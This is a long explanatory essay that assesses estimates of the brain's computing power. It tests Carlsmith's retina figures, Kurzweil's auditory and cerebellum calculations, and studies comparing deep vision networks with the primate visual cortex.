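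The retina's wiring suggests the same conclusion. Baccus thought a working model of the whole retina might need about one simple unit for each cell, or one for every two or three of the cells between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cells. Meister also expected a model to need fewer units than the retina has cells. Carlsmith cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate that the retina has about 1e9 synapses, but didn't know where the number came from. One multiplication and one addition per synapse, 100 times a second, comes to 2e11 FLOP/s. That is 50 times less than Carlsmith's lower figure and 200 times more than Moravec's. Nobody has shown that a model wired like this would predict spikes as well as the networks do.

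Carlsmith's own evidence for waste is a comparison with networks that label photographs. One of these needs about 1e10 FLOP/s to process colour images of 224 by 224 pixels at ten images a second. The salamander network uses twice as much on a black-and-white patch with a twentieth as many pixels. The labelling network plausibly does some of the retina's work, such as finding edges, along with much that the retina doesn't do. But the salamander network runs ten times as many steps a second, so it uses only about four times as much arithmetic per pixel at each step, which weakens the comparison.

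### What the networks still lack

The estimates could also be too low, because neither network is a complete retina. Both work on small black-and-white patches and a narrow range of scenes. Baccus's group had not yet checked whether its model reproduced correlations between cells, and it had not really tested dim light or rapid changes between bright and dim. Baccus still thought full models were close. He expected that networks of the same type, scaled up to the whole retina, would probably be adequate, and that "a fairly small network would likely be enough".

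Chichilnisky was more cautious. He described his field as "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code, then softened this to "somewhat close". His standard was stricter than Baccus's because he meant reproducing every spike in every condition. Retinas also differ between species and between individuals. His laboratory had recorded about 500,000 ganglion cells and 50 billion spikes, but he thought even that might not be enough data, because nobody could show a retina every possible scene.

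Each of these omissions could add to the computation required, though probably not equally. Correlations between cells may add little if they arise from layers that the cells already share. Baccus's laboratory had seen no improvement from adding a fourth layer, though he had sometimes thought that one might be necessary, and he could see an argument for five. Even five layers would not raise the total much if each added layer needed as little arithmetic as the present second layer, which uses about a twentieth as much as the first. Finer spatial detail and colour would add more, because they enlarge the input, where the networks do most of their arithmetic.

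### Whether smaller networks now do as well

In 2020, Carlsmith wrote that further experiments would help, especially ones that emphasised efficiency. Most later research has had other aims. In *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes*, Zheng, Jia and colleagues (2021) combined convolutional and recurrent layers and found that the recurrent connections were key to predicting responses to natural films. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* extended the approach to moving colour images and describes a search for the stimulus that most excites each type of mouse ganglion cell.

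Virgili and Marre's review describes deep networks as the most successful models of the retina so far. It reports that other types of model match their accuracy in some cases, but those models don't necessarily need less computation. Two-layer models, which are usually smaller, do well for still images. In the journal version of the salamander study, a reduced model with three pathways and only two layers reproduced the main features of the response to a missing flash. That response is only one of the retina's many functions, and the researchers found the three pathways by first training the large network.

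Smaller models match the large ones on parts of the task, but the evidence doesn't yet show that they do so for natural films across all types of ganglion cell. Larger models don't always succeed either. Virgili and Marre warn that flexible networks can fit noise in their training data, and cite a 2024 study by Vystrčilová and colleagues in which models generalised poorly even with precautions against this. They propose building in more of what biologists know about the retina, especially its wiring. Baccus had similarly thought that his own network could probably be simpler if it included some of the nonlinear mechanisms found in real cells.

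Artificial retinas may eventually provide a stronger reason to look for small models. For now, the obstacle is connecting a device to the right fibres of the optic nerve. Meister said that people in his field generally agree that, with that connection, they could compute spike trains that would let a blind person see. But the device would have to fit in or on the patient's head, and Chichilnisky noted that large neural networks need complex hardware that uses a lot of power.

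## Kurzweil's estimate from the auditory pathway

Ray Kurzweil applied the functional method to hearing in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. He started from the engineer Lloyd Watts's computer model of the auditory pathway, the chain of brain regions that processes sound. Watts had been building the model since 1998. The matched task was sound localisation, or working out where a sound comes from.

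### From the ear to the cortex

The cochlea, a coiled tube in the inner ear, separates sound by frequency. High notes make one end vibrate most strongly, and low notes the other. About 30,000 nerve fibres run from each cochlea to the brainstem, and each fibre responds best to one frequency. Later regions of the auditory pathway keep this ordering by frequency, which Hendelman compares to a musical scale in *Special senses pathways summary*.

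The fibres end in the cochlear nucleus, where several types of cell process the same input. Some register how strong each frequency is, and some extract precise timing. Others relay the signals to the superior olive, also in the brainstem, which compares the input from the two ears.

A sound from the right reaches the right ear up to about two-thirds of a millisecond before it reaches the left. It is also louder in the right ear, because the head blocks some of the sound from reaching the left ear. One part of the superior olive compares arrival times and another part compares loudness. These comparisons give little information about whether a sound comes from above or below. People judge that from the folds of the outer ear, which strengthen some frequencies and weaken others depending on the sound's direction.

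The inferior colliculus, in the midbrain, combines the results. The signals then pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the auditory cortex.

### The calculation

Kurzweil reported Watts's estimate that human-level localisation would take 1e11 calculations per second. He added that the regions of auditory cortex responsible for this work hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons. The whole brain would then need a thousand times as much:

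1e11 calculations per second × 1,000 = 1e14 calculations per second

In the general formula, the 1e11 includes the human-level factor, because it is an estimate for a program as good as a person. The task share is 1, and the scaling factor, based on neuron count, is 1,000. A calculation here is roughly a FLOP. Kurzweil took the result as support for Moravec's estimate, which was also 1e14.

Kurzweil says the regions hold "at least" 0.1% of the brain's neurons. If they hold more, the scaling factor is below 1,000, so 1e14 is an upper bound under his own assumptions. If they held 1%, the estimate would be 1e13.

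Kurzweil gave no source for the 0.1%. For Watts's work he cited a paper on simulating networks of spiking neurons and another on the mechanics of the cochlea, and neither title suggests an estimate for localisation. Watts's article and talk of 2007 and 2008 don't mention the 1e11 figure, so it is unclear how it was derived.

### What Watts had built

Watts went to the California Institute of Technology in 1989 to study the human auditory pathway in Carver Mead's group, according to MIT Technology Review's *Clear calls*. He later founded a company, Audience, to turn that research into products. He built a working model of each stage of the pathway and checked it with the neuroscientists who had done the original research on that stage.

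In *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience*, Watts (2007) reported that by 2002 he had demonstrated software that displayed the cochlea's output in real time, computed the time and loudness differences between two microphones, and detected several pitches at once. He expected that a realistic model of the whole pathway might be finished between 2015 and 2020, after a decade of work by a large team. In *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway*, Watts (2012) wrote that by 2003 the models of the cochlea and brainstem could run "in isolation". Kurzweil therefore scaled up from a model that did not yet exist as a whole, although he described it as a work in progress.

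The demonstrations ran on ordinary personal computers, which had just reached 1 GHz and could do perhaps a few billion simple operations a second. This was enough for the basic comparison between the ears. Suppose a program splits the sound at each ear into 500 frequency bands, samples each band 16,000 times a second and does 20 operations on every sample. For two ears, this takes 2 × 500 × 16,000 × 20 = 3.2e8 operations per second.

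To find the time difference, the program can then shift the left ear's signal against the right ear's in each band and measure how well they match at each of 100 possible delays. With one multiplication and one addition per delay, this takes 500 × 100 × 2 × 16,000 = 1.6e9 operations per second. The total is about 2e9, a fiftieth of the 1e11 that Kurzweil reported. The rest was presumably an allowance for a finer simulation, or for things the software couldn't yet do, such as coping with echoes and competing sounds.

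Some of this arithmetic replaces the mechanics of the cochlea rather than neurons. The cochlea lies outside the brain and separates frequencies with fluid and a vibrating membrane. An estimate that scales up by the brain's neurons should leave this arithmetic out. It is only a sixth of the total in the example, but a detailed simulation of cochlear mechanics could require much more computation.

### Which neurons do the work

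Kurzweil assigned sound localisation to the auditory cortex, but the parts of Watts's model that compare signals from the two ears represent the superior olive, which is in the brainstem. Kurzweil described this correctly later in the same book. According to Watts, studies from 2003 to 2011 were still clarifying which cortical regions separate mixed sounds. Kurzweil's calculation therefore divides the compute for one set of neurons by the size of a different set.

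The mismatch matters because the brainstem's auditory regions are much smaller than the auditory cortex. If they held a million neurons, for example, they would make up 0.001% of the brain, and scaling the same 1e11 by 100,000 would give 1e16 for the whole brain. But people may need the cortex to localise sounds as well as they do, especially in difficult conditions. The estimate should then count both the brainstem regions and the cortex, and Kurzweil's 0.1% may be too low.

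The auditory cortex helps recognise voices, follow speech and hear music as well as localise sounds, so a task share of 1 is hard to defend for it. Researchers still debate whether the cortex processes a sound's identity and location in separate pathways.

In *What and where manifolds emerge and align with perception*, Chen, Yang and Wang (2026) trained neural networks only to localise sounds, and found that the networks also came to separate sounds by type of voice, reverberation and spectral detail. If the brain works in the same way, no fixed fraction of the cortex belongs to localisation. The result also suggests that a system that can localise sounds needs little extra computation for some kinds of recognition, which would make Kurzweil's omission less serious. It doesn't show that understanding a sentence also takes little extra computation.

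### Did the model match human hearing?

Kurzweil wrote that Watts's software could locate and identify sounds much as people do, and could pick out one speaker from background noise. Watts's published results support a narrower claim. One figure shows the model's response to a sound to the right of two microphones. Another shows the software isolating a voice from a street-corner recording that also contains a passing car, a second talker and a ringing phone. Neither figure gives a localization error in degrees or compares the software with human listeners in the same conditions.

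Detecting a difference in loudness between the ears may not be enough to locate a sound precisely. *Learning spatial hearing via innate mechanisms* describes a simple model of the part of the superior olive that compares loudness. The model can tell left from right but is too coarse to give the exact angle, so its designers used it to train a larger neural network that could.

Kurzweil also conflated two tasks, introducing Watts's software through "stream separation" (pulling one sound out of a mixture) but then giving the compute for localisation. Stream separation uses location as one clue among several. Watts's later system, for instance, labelled each component of the sound with its pitch, position and onset time, grouped components with similar labels, and rebuilt the voice from one group.

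By then Watts was building chips that remove background noise from phone calls. He acknowledged that the product had diverged from the brain, which computes with spikes and doesn't need to turn its results back into audio. In slides for a talk also called *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience*, Watts (2008) reported a test by an outside company in which calls received better ratings with the noise suppression on. The test measured call quality, which a product can improve without hearing as well as a person.

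Machines still had trouble locating sounds amid echoes and competing sounds long after 2005. *Exploiting Deep Neural Networks and Head Movements for Robust Binaural Localisation* (2019) described machine localisation in such conditions as "usually unreliable", even with more than two microphones. People also locate sounds less accurately as noise increases, as *Binaural Localization Model for Speech in Noise* (2025) notes. A fair test of human-level performance therefore has to compare people and machines across a range of conditions.

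### Neural networks that hear like people

Josh McDermott's group at MIT has since made that kind of comparison. In *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, Francl and McDermott (2022) gave a neural network simulated human ears and trained it to localise sounds in a virtual environment, using the sounds' true positions rather than human answers. The trained network localised sounds accurately in realistic noise and reverberation.

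The researchers then ran simulated experiments on the network. Like people, it gave extra weight to the beginning of a sound, which helps in a room because the direct sound arrives before its echoes. It also had a limited ability to localise several sounds at once. Networks of this kind rely on time differences at some frequencies and loudness differences at others, as people do. When Francl and McDermott trained the network without reverberation, noise or natural sounds, it behaved less like people.

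These shared limitations are better evidence of a matched task than anything Kurzweil had, because a machine that was merely accurate might solve the problem differently, for example by using cues that people can't hear. But the match is in behaviour, so we can't tell from it which neurons the network replaces. The simulated ears handle the cochlea separately, so the trained part stands in for the whole pathway from the cochlear nucleus to the cortex, and the scaling factor should be based on all of it.

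Similar networks resemble people on other hearing tasks. In *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics in pitch perception*, Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021) found that their best networks reproduced many features of human pitch judgments. In *From sound to source*, Alavilli and McDermott (2026) tested how well people and networks recognise everyday sounds, including several at a time. Networks trained on such mixtures came close to human accuracy. Traditional models of the cochlea and auditory cortex, trained on the same task, matched people less well.

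These networks resemble the brain itself less closely. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* describes them as the best current predictors of responses in human auditory cortex, but reports "significant discrepancies" with people. Its simulations used separate networks for recognising words and localising sounds. A machine that did all of the auditory cortex's work might therefore need several such networks, though Chen and colleagues' result suggests they might be able to share their early layers.

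### Redoing the estimate

These researchers wanted to explain human hearing, and they had no particular reason to make their networks small or to count operations. An invented network of a similar kind gives a sense of the scale. Suppose its input has 40 frequency bands for each ear, sampled 10,000 times a second. Its first layer has 32 types of unit, each covering 3 bands, 30 samples and both ears, which makes 180 weights. Applying every type at every position takes:

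32 types × 40 bands × 10,000 samples × 180 weights × 2 operations = 4.6e9 FLOP/s

Later layers usually process shortened versions of the signal. If together they doubled the total computation, the network would need about 1e10 FLOP/s, a tenth of the figure Kurzweil used.

Much of this compute comes from sampling the signal so often. *Models optimized for real-world tasks reveal the task-dependent necessity of precise temporal coding in hearing* trained networks on simulated nerve signals with more or less exact timing, and found that the precision needed depended on the task. A network for a task that tolerates coarser timing could process far fewer samples, so scaling up from localisation may overstate the compute needed for other kinds of hearing.

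The table combines three figures for localisation with three sizes for the region. Of the three figures, 1e9 is roughly what a personal computer could do when Watts gave his demonstrations, 1e10 is for the invented network, and 1e11 is the estimate Kurzweil reported. The results are new except the 1e14 in the middle column, which is Kurzweil's.

| Compute for localisation, per second | Region holds 1% of neurons | Region holds 0.1% | Region holds 0.001% |
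|---|---|---|---|
| 1e9 | 1e11 | 1e12 | 1e14 |
| 1e10 | 1e12 | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| 1e11 | 1e13 | 1e14 | 1e16 |

Some corners of the table are less plausible than others. The 1e9 figure covers only the simple comparisons that Watts demonstrated, so pairing it with 1% of the brain, which would include much of the cortex, almost certainly gives too low an answer. Pairing 1e11 with 0.001% gives too high an answer if part of that compute does the work of the cortex. Kurzweil's 1e14 is between these extremes, but the choice of region alone can raise it a hundredfold or lower it tenfold. None of the entries corrects for the cortex's other work. Such a correction would raise the estimates that count cortical neurons.

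In his 2008 slides, Watts estimated that the whole brain performs about 1e16 operations per second, a hundred times the result Kurzweil drew from his work. Watts did not use localisation for this estimate. The slides list it next to a count of 1e14 synapses, which suggests about 100 operations per synapse each second. The two men weren't independent, since Kurzweil disclosed in 2005 that he advised Audience, and Watts's slides reproduced one of Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power.

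Kurzweil didn't think his forecast needed a precise estimate of the brain's computing power. He expected the computing power available for a given price to double every year, and the doubling time to shrink. He calculated that if his estimate were a thousand times too low, his predictions would be delayed by only about eight years.

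## Kurzweil's estimate from a cerebellum simulation

Kurzweil's 2005 book contains another estimate, based on the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons in about a tenth of its volume. He took a University of Texas simulation of about 1e4 cerebellar neurons and scaled the computation it required up to the whole brain, which gave 1e15 calculations per second. The Texas program calculates each neuron's activity separately, whereas Watts's model of hearing reproduces what each region does to a signal. It is therefore doubtful that Kurzweil's figure is a functional estimate.

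### The circuit and the conditioned blink

The cerebellum repeats one small circuit many times, with only a few types of neuron. Mossy fibres bring in information about the body and the world, such as the position of a limb or the sound of a tone. They excite granule cells, tiny neurons that each receive input from about four mossy fibres. The granule cells excite the much larger Purkinje cells. Li, Hausknecht and colleagues (2012) give about 80,000 granule cells for each Purkinje cell in *Using a million cell simulation of the cerebellum*. Purkinje cells inhibit the nucleus cells, whose firing is the cerebellum's output.

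Each Purkinje cell also receives one climbing fibre, which carries a teaching signal. When the climbing fibre fires, it weakens the synapses from the granule cells that were active just beforehand. The next time the same input arrives, the Purkinje cell fires less and the nucleus cells fire more.

The best-studied task that depends on this circuit is the conditioned eyeblink. An experimenter plays a tone to a rabbit and, a fraction of a second later, blows a puff of air at its eye. After many repetitions the rabbit closes its eye in response to the tone, just before the puff arrives. Mossy fibres carry the tone signal to the cerebellum, climbing fibres carry the puff signal, and the nucleus cells drive the learned blink. Researchers can therefore give a simulated cerebellum the same two signals and compare its output with the behaviour of real animals.

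The circuit has to learn when to blink as well as whether to blink. In the Texas simulation, described in *Timing Mechanisms in the Cerebellum* (Medina, Garcia and colleagues, 2000), different sets of granule cells are active at different times during the tone. The climbing fibre weakens the synapses of the set that fires shortly before the puff, so the Purkinje cells go quiet at about that moment and the eyelid closes. This may not fully explain timing in animals. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* lists several other proposed mechanisms, including rhythmic activity in the cells that give rise to the climbing fibres.

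### The calculation

Kurzweil's arithmetic has two steps:

1e8 calculations per second ÷ 1e4 neurons = 1e4 per neuron

1e4 per neuron × 1e11 neurons = 1e15 calculations per second

In the general formula, the human-level factor and the task share are both 1, and the scaling factor is 1e7, by neuron count.

In a later chapter, Kurzweil says that Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and their colleagues built the simulation with more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses. Nearly all the neurons were granule cells, with only 20 Purkinje cells and 6 nucleus cells. Li and colleagues, who include Mauk, say this simulation had 12,000 granule cells rather than Kurzweil's 10,000, a difference too small to matter here.

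The figure of 1e8 calculations per second is harder to trace because Kurzweil gives no reference for it, but the group's later work allows a rough check. In the larger version that Li and colleagues built, each granule cell needs 128 bytes, or 32 single-precision numbers, and the program reads or writes all of them at every one-millisecond time step. If the program does one operation on each number, a granule cell takes about 3e4 operations per second. Kurzweil's figure works out to only 10 operations per cell per step, or 1e4 per second. It may be a little low, but it is plausible, and the higher figure would raise his estimate for the brain only to 3e15 calculations per second.

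Scaling by neuron count makes a bigger difference. The simulation has about 26 synapses per neuron, whereas Kurzweil put the brain's average at about 1,000. If the computation needed depends mainly on the number of synapses, the simulation uses about 330 calculations per synapse each second, and a brain with 1e14 synapses would need 3e16 calculations per second. The per-synapse figure is too high, because some of the program's work goes into updating the neurons themselves. Still, the simulated network consists almost entirely of the brain's smallest neurons, so it is a poor guide to how much computation an average neuron needs.

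### Which behaviour the simulation reproduced

Kurzweil reported that the simulation matched conditioning experiments on people and animals reasonably well after the researchers had tuned its parameters. It learned to blink at the tone and unlearned the response when the tone came repeatedly without the puff. Removing parts of the simulated network had effects similar to those of real damage in rabbits.

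The simulation also made a successful prediction. In his dissertation, *Cerebellar mechanisms for motor learning* (2000), Medina argued that unlearning erases the changes at the granule cells' synapses but leaves some of the changes where mossy fibres meet nucleus cells, so an animal that has lost the response should relearn it quickly. He confirmed this by temporarily disconnecting the cerebellar cortex, the outer layer that contains the granule and Purkinje cells, at different stages of unlearning and relearning.

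The match was incomplete, though. With 250 or 750 milliseconds between the start of the tone and the puff, the simulation learned to blink at the right time. At 1,000 milliseconds it did very poorly, and at 1,150 it learned nothing, although rabbits can still learn at that interval. Li and colleagues increased the number of granule cells 87-fold, to 1,048,576. The larger simulation did better at 1,000 milliseconds but still failed at 1,150.

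If a simulation needs more neurons to match the animal's performance, the estimate for the brain should rise. Kurzweil's estimate doesn't, because he divides by the number of simulated neurons. A simulation with 87 times the neurons and 87 times the computation would give the same 1e15.

### Simulating a circuit and matching its function

Kurzweil introduced his estimates as examples of functional simulation, which replicates what a region does as a whole "rather than simulating each neuron". Later in the same book, he contrasted Watts's model with the Texas cerebellum model, which reproduces individual neurons and connections and so isn't a functional simulation by his own definition.

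The program uses a standard simplified neuron model called leaky integrate-and-fire. At every millisecond it calculates each neuron's voltage from the current flowing in through its synapses and the charge leaking out. When the voltage passes a threshold, the program records a spike and sends it to the connected neurons. It doesn't model the ion channels that produce the spike in a real cell. Estimating the computation needed for one such neuron and multiplying by 1e11 is the mechanistic method, and the calculation doesn't use the fact that the simulation learned to blink.

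The Texas simulation is more useful to the mechanistic method than to the functional one. For Carlsmith, a mechanistic estimate has to include enough detail to replicate the brain's performance, and usually nobody knows how much is enough. The simulation is evidence that simple neurons with one-millisecond steps come close to the brain's performance for one circuit and one kind of learning, eyeblink conditioning.

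Kurzweil's cerebellum figure comes from a neuron count and doesn't measure the compute that the cerebellum's job requires. This weakens an argument he made from the agreement between his estimates. Moravec's retina and Watts's hearing model both led to 1e14 and the cerebellum to 1e15, and Kurzweil thought that such close answers corroborated the approach. He then adopted 1e16 as a more conservative figure. The agreement may lend some support to the number, but it gives less support to the assumption that every region needs a similar amount of compute for its size.

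A program that only had to time a blink could need very little computation. *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning in continuous time* describes a version of the task with just two variables, the time and the position of the eyelid, and two actions, opening and closing it. A short program could store the learned delay, run a timer from the start of the tone, and adjust the delay after each puff. At about 10 operations per millisecond, it would need 1e4 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of the simulation's 1e8. Scaling this up by neuron count gives 1e11 operations per second for the whole brain, or one per neuron.

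That figure is not credible either, because it treats one blink as the whole job of 10,000 neurons, and the same circuit can learn many other things. *A Computational Mechanism for Unified Gain and Timing Control in the Cerebellum* (Yamazaki and Nagao, 2012) used a different model, originally built to explain eyeblink timing, to reproduce some features of how animals adjust the eye movements that follow a moving scene.

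In *Machine Learning Capabilities of a Simulated Cerebellum*, Hausknecht, Li and colleagues in the Texas group tested the million-cell version of their simulation on six tasks, from eyelid conditioning to recognising handwritten digits. It balanced a pole on a moving cart perfectly after as few as eight attempts, with frequent error signals that the researchers had designed for the task. It did badly when it had to learn from delayed rewards, which fits the view that another part of the brain, the basal ganglia, handles that kind of learning.

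Pole balancing shows the same gap in computation. The researchers' simplest comparison program pushed the cart in whichever direction the pole was leaning, which kept the pole up until the cart ran out of track. A standard engineering controller would also use the cart's position and the speeds of the cart and pole. This takes four multiplications and three additions per step, or 7e3 operations per second at 1,000 steps a second. At 3e4 operations per second per neuron, the million-cell simulation needs about 3e10, four million times as much. But an engineer has to choose the controller's four weights for this one task, while the simulation learned the task with the same internal settings it had used for blinking.

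A fairer matched task would be learning to produce any well-timed output from several hundred input signals. A program could keep ten delayed copies of each of the 500 mossy-fibre signals in the original simulation. At each step it would multiply the 5,000 values by weights, add the results and adjust the weights in proportion to the error. This takes about 2e4 operations per step, or 2e7 per second at one-millisecond steps. The estimate for the whole brain would then be 2e14 operations per second, a fifth of Kurzweil's, or 2e13 with ten-millisecond steps. It is unclear whether such a simple program could learn everything the circuit can, since it can't respond to combinations of signals as granule cells can.

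Hausknecht and colleagues list much smaller, earlier cerebellar models with 1 to 100,000 neurons, several of which controlled robots. The largest learned when to swing a bat at a baseball, which they consider the same task as eyelid conditioning.

### Larger and faster simulations

Kurzweil expected the Texas simulation would not be difficult to enlarge, and he was right. Li and colleagues first ran the million-cell version as an ordinary program on a single processor core, which took about 600 seconds to simulate five seconds of activity. Eight cores only halved the time, because the program spent much of its time waiting for data from memory. Graphics processors (GPUs) were far better suited to simulating the granule cells, because every cell needs the same calculation and the cards read memory much faster. One GTX 580 card cut the time to nine seconds.

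Other groups have since built larger or faster cerebellar models. In *Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model* (2016), Gosui and Yamazaki ran more than a million neurons in real time on four GPUs, which let them simulate five days of eye-movement learning. In *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (2020), Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki simulated 68 billion neurons, roughly as many as a human cerebellum contains. The K computer, a Japanese supercomputer, took 578 seconds to simulate each second of activity using 82,944 of its processors.

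The last column of the table gives the computing power per neuron that each machine would need to run the simulation in real time. Each value is the machine's peak speed times the number of seconds it took to simulate one second, divided by the number of neurons. The peak speeds are about 1e12 FLOP/s for the GTX 275, 1.6e12 for the GTX 580 and 1e16 for the K computer. The speed used for Gosui and Yamazaki's cards, a few times 1e12 each, is an assumption.

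| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Time for one simulated second | Peak FLOP/s per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, first GPU version | 1e6 | one GTX 275 | 6 s | 6e6 |
| Li and colleagues, improved version | 1e6 | one GTX 580 | 1.8 s | 3e6 |
| Gosui and Yamazaki | over 1e6 | four GPUs | 1 s or less | about 1e7 |
| Yamaura and colleagues | 6.8e10 | K computer | 578 s | 9e7 |

These figures, multiplied by 1e11 neurons, would put the brain at 3e17 to 9e18 FLOP/s, hundreds or thousands of times above Kurzweil's 1e15. But they are upper limits on the arithmetic, and probably very loose ones. The count from the granule cells' data suggested about 3e4 operations per neuron, a hundredth of what the GTX 580 could have done in the same time. The rest of the card's capacity was mostly idle while data moved around. The K computer's figure is higher, even though each of its processors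 handled only about 820,000 neurons, fewer than the GTX 580 did.

Better software could close part of this gap. *Real-Time Simulation of a Cerebellar Scaffold Model on Graphics Processing Units* describes moving an existing, more detailed model of the circuit onto GPUs, which made it about 100 times faster and let it run faster than real time. The researchers expected to simulate larger circuits in real time just by adding more GPUs.

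Adding biological detail increases the computation required. *Cellular-resolution mapping uncovers spatial adaptive filtering at the rat cerebellum input stage* describes a model of about 400,000 neurons that includes the biophysics of individual cells and advances in steps of 0.025 milliseconds. The model takes 40 steps for each one in the Texas simulation, with more arithmetic in every step, and its largest runs needed a supercomputer.

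Researchers also choose the number of neurons. Yamaura and colleagues tested their simulation of 68 billion neurons on the optokinetic response, in which the eyes follow a moving scene, and it produced activity patterns like those seen in animals. Gosui and Yamazaki had used about a million neurons to study learning in the same eye movement. The larger simulation took far more computation to run, but its task was no harder.

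## How closely deep vision networks resemble the visual cortex

Neural networks that label photographs do a job that people do with their visual cortex, the group of areas at the back of the brain that process signals from the eyes. On some tests the networks are about as accurate as people, but accuracy doesn't show how much of the visual cortex's work a network does, because nobody has a complete list of that work. Since 2014 neuroscientists have compared the two more closely by checking whether activity inside a network predicts the firing of neurons in an animal looking at the same pictures. Early studies found that the best networks predicted about half of the explainable variance, the part of the variation in a neuron's response that isn't noise. Larger and more accurate networks have not done much better since.

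### From V1 to the inferior temporal cortex

Signals from the eyes enter the cortex at V1, the primary visual cortex. The ventral stream, the most important route for recognising objects, runs forward from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), in the lower part of the temporal lobe. Macaque monkeys have a similar series of areas, and most recordings of individual neurons in these areas come from macaques.

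A typical V1 neuron responds to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the scene, so when an object moves or turns, different V1 neurons respond. Many V2 neurons also respond to the texture of a surface, and V4 neurons respond to more complex shapes and tolerate more change in position and size. V4 supplies most of the input to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). In IT, the pattern of firing depends strongly on what the object is, and much less on its position, its size or the background. A weighted sum of the activity of IT neurons is often enough to tell a car from a face, as Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) explain in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*.

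Convolutional networks are organized similarly, with early layers that respond to small, simple patterns and later layers that combine them. Some of this likeness is deliberate, because their designers borrowed the idea from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's proposal that V1 builds complicated responses from simpler ones.

### Half of the explainable variance

For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of macaques while the monkeys viewed 5,760 images. The images showed animals, cars, faces and other objects in many positions and sizes on unrelated backgrounds. The researchers then gave the same images to thousands of small convolutional networks and scored each one on how well it sorted the objects into categories and how well it predicted the neurons' responses.

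To predict a neuron, they fitted a linear map. They took the values that the units in one layer produced for each image, x1, x2 and so on, and looked for weights that brought this sum as close as possible to the neuron's average response:

predicted response = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn + constant

Researchers fitted the weights on one set of images, calculated the weighted sum for images they had left out, and compared the results with the neuron's actual responses. Each neuron gets its own set of fitted weights, but the fitting doesn't change the network's internal weights.

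Networks that sorted objects more accurately also predicted IT better. The correlation between the two scores was 0.55 among randomly chosen networks and 0.78 among networks the researchers had optimised for sorting. The networks that sorted best predicted IT as well as networks optimised for that prediction. The researchers then built a four-layer network that matched human accuracy on the test images. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer explained 51.7% of the explainable variance in V4, more than the top layer did.

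The researchers also tested whether the network predicted IT responses well only because IT neurons respond to categories. A hypothetical model given the correct category of every image predicted these responses less well than the network did. IT neurons therefore respond to more than an image's category, and the network captures some of this.

Cadieu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, compared how easily a simple program could read an object's category from a network layer and from IT recordings. For a fair comparison, they used 80 network units and 80 recording sites, and added noise to the network to match that in the recordings. The best network matched IT on this test, but no network accounted for all the explainable variance in IT's responses.

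Recordings of V4 predicted IT activity about as well as the networks did overall, but V4 and the networks did well at different IT sites. Across sites, the scores of the two best networks had a correlation of 0.96, while the scores of V4 and the best network had a correlation of only 0.48. The two networks therefore seem to have the same gaps, and V4 neurons may carry information that both lack.

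Santiago Cadena and colleagues extended the comparison to V1 in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019). A network trained to label images explained 51.6% of the explainable variance, and one trained directly on the V1 recordings did about equally well.

These percentages depend on the recordings and on how researchers correct for noise. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports typical noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT. Squaring them gives explained variance of about 90% and 77%, far more than Yamins and colleagues found.

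### Larger networks and better classifiers

Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an online leaderboard for this kind of comparison. Anyone can submit a network, and the organisers score it on recordings they keep private. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes the overall score as a combination of neural and behavioural tests.

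In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) used Brain-Score's tests to see whether larger networks match the cortex better. They trained more than 600 networks from scratch, varying the design, the size and the number of training images. For each brain area, they fitted a linear map on 90% of the images and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. For behaviour, they checked whether a network confused the same objects as primates do.

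Both kinds of match improved with more training compute at first, but the match to neurons levelled off. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a curve to each, with C standing for training compute in units of 1e13 FLOPs:

- Match to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)
- Match to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

The table gives values calculated from these curves. As a guide to the scale, ResNet-152 took about 1e19 FLOPs to train.

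| Training compute, FLOPs | Match to neurons | Match to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1e17 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 1e19 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 1e21 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Limit of the curve | 0.48 | 1 |

The limit of 0.48 is close to Yamins and colleagues' 48.5% only by coincidence, since the first is an average of scores based on correlation and the second is a share of variance. The formula that gives a limit of 1 for behaviour also implies that a score of 0.9 would take about 1e32 FLOPs, far more than any training run so far. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

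More compute improved the match to IT more than the match to V1 or V2. Networks with different designs reached similar scores, and training without labels did not remove the limit.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that the best classifiers have become worse models of IT. They compared how well networks matched IT with the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The match improved until accuracy reached about 70%, when the best networks explained about half of the neural variance. Beyond that, the best match at each level of accuracy fell as accuracy rose. The claim goes back to *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023).

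Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal in a second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different places in natural images. They tested several hundred networks, of which 111 labelled images about as accurately as people. EVA-02, a 2023 network that labelled images more accurately than people, predicted activity in IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

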